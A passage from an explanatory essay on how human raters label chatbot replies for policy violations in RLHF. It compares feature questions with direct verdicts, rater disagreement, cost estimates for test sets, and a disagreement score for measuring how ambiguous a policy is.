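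Coyne also recommends splitting the work, but among different groups. Pharmacists would judge whether the dose is right, trained raters would apply the company's policy, and a representative group might decide whether chatbots should give doses at all. Each group could still give a direct verdict on its own question, so no rater would have to do three jobs and nobody would have to compute a policy violation from a checklist. As Coyne acknowledges, someone still has to decide how much each group's answer counts, and that decision raises the same problem of roles.

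Feature questions seem better when the rule's author would accept the formula's result in every case, even odd ones. If the author would want to make exceptions after seeing the reply, raters should be able to make them too.

### Verdicts with reasons

A developer can ask raters for a verdict first and then for the features that justify it, as Balagopalan and colleagues did. This keeps the direct verdict and provides much of the audit trail, but raters needed extra time for this task.

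The reasons shouldn't later serve as feature labels, however, because raters tend to report features less often when they also give a verdict. If the company changes its policy and recomputes the verdicts from old reasons, the new verdicts will still partly reflect the judgments raters made under the old policy.

Raters may also need practice in applying the standard. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people compared routes in a simple delivery game. The researchers taught one group to count the points earned along each route and another to also consider how good the route's end position was. Each group's choices matched its standard more closely than untrained people's choices did. When other participants learned one of the standards and then judged a different game, only the simpler standard had a clear effect. The groups in the first test had just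 ten people each and nobody was judging a chatbot, but the results suggest that a company should keep its standard simple and have raters practice on replies like the ones they will label.

### A small set of direct verdicts

Balagopalan and colleagues say the "simplest intervention" is to collect a test set of direct verdicts for the setting where the model will be used. A developer who already has thousands of feature labels can keep them for training and use the new verdicts to measure how often the model flags replies that people would accept. For 500 replies with 20 raters each, at one minute per judgment and $12 an hour, the raters would be paid $2,000 in total. If about 400 of the replies are acceptable and the model wrongly flags 10% of them, the estimate of that rate should be accurate to within about 3 points. Asking a separate group the feature questions about the same replies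 would roughly double the cost, but it would let the developer measure the gap between the two kinds of label for its own policy instead of estimating it from results on photographs of food.

A test set only measures the problem. To reduce it, Balagopalan and colleagues suggest further training on direct verdicts (*fine-tuning*), though they haven't shown that it works. In the most favorable of their comparisons, 1,400 direct answers were about as useful as 28,000 feature-based ones. A developer might therefore do well to train on a small set of direct verdicts alone, and should compare this with fine-tuning before paying for both kinds of label. In either case, the training data must exclude the replies in the test set, or the test will overstate the model's performance.

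### Several labels for each reply

With only a few raters, the majority label for the paracetamol reply depends largely on who happens to be on the panel. If 55% of the whole pool would report the feature, a panel of five has a 59% chance of labeling the reply a "violation". If 40% would report a rule violation, the chance is 32%. Two panels answering the same question will often disagree, and a dataset that stores only the majority label does not show this.

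Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual raters' answers for two preference datasets that had been released with only combined answers. Raters had clearly different preferences on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Most of the disagreements came from causes such as different tastes in response length or unclear requests, not from mistakes.

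Keeping every answer doesn't guarantee that a model will learn from the disagreement. When the researchers trained a standard reward model on majority labels from the first dataset, it gave its preferred reply an average probability of 0.79 when raters had agreed and 0.80 when they were divided. Training on every individual answer lowered these averages to 0.67 and 0.66, so the model's confidence still barely differed between the two kinds of pair. Models that predicted a range of rewards for each reply were better at detecting divided opinion. Given one divided pair and one pair from the rest, the researchers' versions ranked the divided pair as more divisive 58 to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The improvement is modest, but such a model costs less than hiring several raters for every new reply.

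An LLM judge is a poor substitute for the missing answers. In the same research, when raters were split between a reply that complied and one that refused, the judge picked the one that complied 68% of the time and called a tie only 13% of the time. Training on such a judge's choices might therefore produce a model that refuses less often, regardless of the feature labels.

Some disagreement between raters doesn't reflect their opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters sometimes have no view and answer only because the form requires an answer. Removing the least consistent raters from their data changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, nearly as much as the gap in the paracetamol example. A developer who finds a gap between two groups should check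 whether one group just contains more careless raters.

The developer can check raters' consistency by repeating some items in a later session and asking about others in different words that mean the same thing. If a tenth of the items appear twice, labeling costs about 10% more. Repetition won't catch a rater who consistently thinks that "advice" includes any mention of a dose. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about words like "helpful". To find such misreadings, the developer has to ask raters how they understood the question.

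### Testing the policy for ambiguity

A developer can look for such misunderstandings before paying for any labels. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure a policy's ambiguity by how much people disagree when they apply it to a set of test cases. Each rater says whether the policy permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. Someone who thinks the policy clearly allows the case counts as 1, someone who thinks it clearly forbids it counts as 0, and someone whose two answers conflict counts as 0.5. If the average is x, the disagreement score for the case is

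4x(1 − x).

Each test case scores 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if opinion is evenly split. The policy's DELTA score is the average over all test cases.

If 40 of 100 raters think the paracetamol reply breaks the policy and the rest think it is allowed, x is 0.6 and the score is 0.96. If 55 raters think it breaks the policy, the score is 0.99. Either score means the policy is almost as unclear as it could be about this reply. Clarifying in the policy whether leaflet doses count as individual advice might help more than choosing between the feature question and the rule question.

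The test is fairly cheap. In the main human study, each participant earned $6 for applying two policies on campus speech to 20 cases, which took a median of 18 minutes. At that rate, comparing two drafts of a policy with 30 participants would cost $180 in pay. The scores are useful only for comparing drafts on the same cases with the same kind of raters, and easy cases will make any policy look clear.

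Simulated raters are cheaper still. When a language model played the raters, its ranking of the 20 campus policies correlated at 0.48 with the human ranking. That is good enough for choosing which drafts to examine more closely, but not for replacing human raters.

Language models can also help rewrite unclear rules. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, had five models apply 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the scenarios. The researchers then had a model revise five ambiguous rules until a judge model, told to read them in 12 different ways, reached nearly the same verdicts each time.

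The revisions may have changed what the rules require. One rule said a response must "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty, and the revised version says it must not "promote or condone" them. Most of the seven people who reviewed the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the new wording allows a chatbot to stay neutral. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a related worry about judges who ask a chatbot for the ordinary meaning of a word, which assumes there is one correct answer. If a company relies on a model to define "individual medical advice", it may end up with a consistent policy that nobody there chose. Someone responsible for the policy should approve the change.

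### Publishing the prompt

Balagopalan and colleagues want dataset and model producers to disclose the exact labeling prompts, say what uses the labels are suited for, and warn users if a model that judges violations was trained on feature labels. There is no direct evidence that disclosure improves labels, but outsiders can't interpret a violation rate without knowing the question raters were asked and how it appeared on screen.

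The introduction to the task can affect raters' answers, as the question can. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), changing what people believed about a self-driving car's abilities changed which driving they preferred. Raters who have just read that a chatbot is as reliable as a pharmacist might accept the paracetamol reply more readily. A useful disclosure would therefore include everything the raters saw, along with who they were, how many labeled each reply and how the developer combined their answers.

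Publishing a page of instructions takes almost no effort, but it can help people find gaps in a policy and may embarrass a company. Coyne worries that developers who advertise their raters' independent judgment while controlling the result make the raters seem partly responsible for harm the chatbot does. If the published form includes the question "Which best fits company policy?", the company can't credibly say that the public made the decision.
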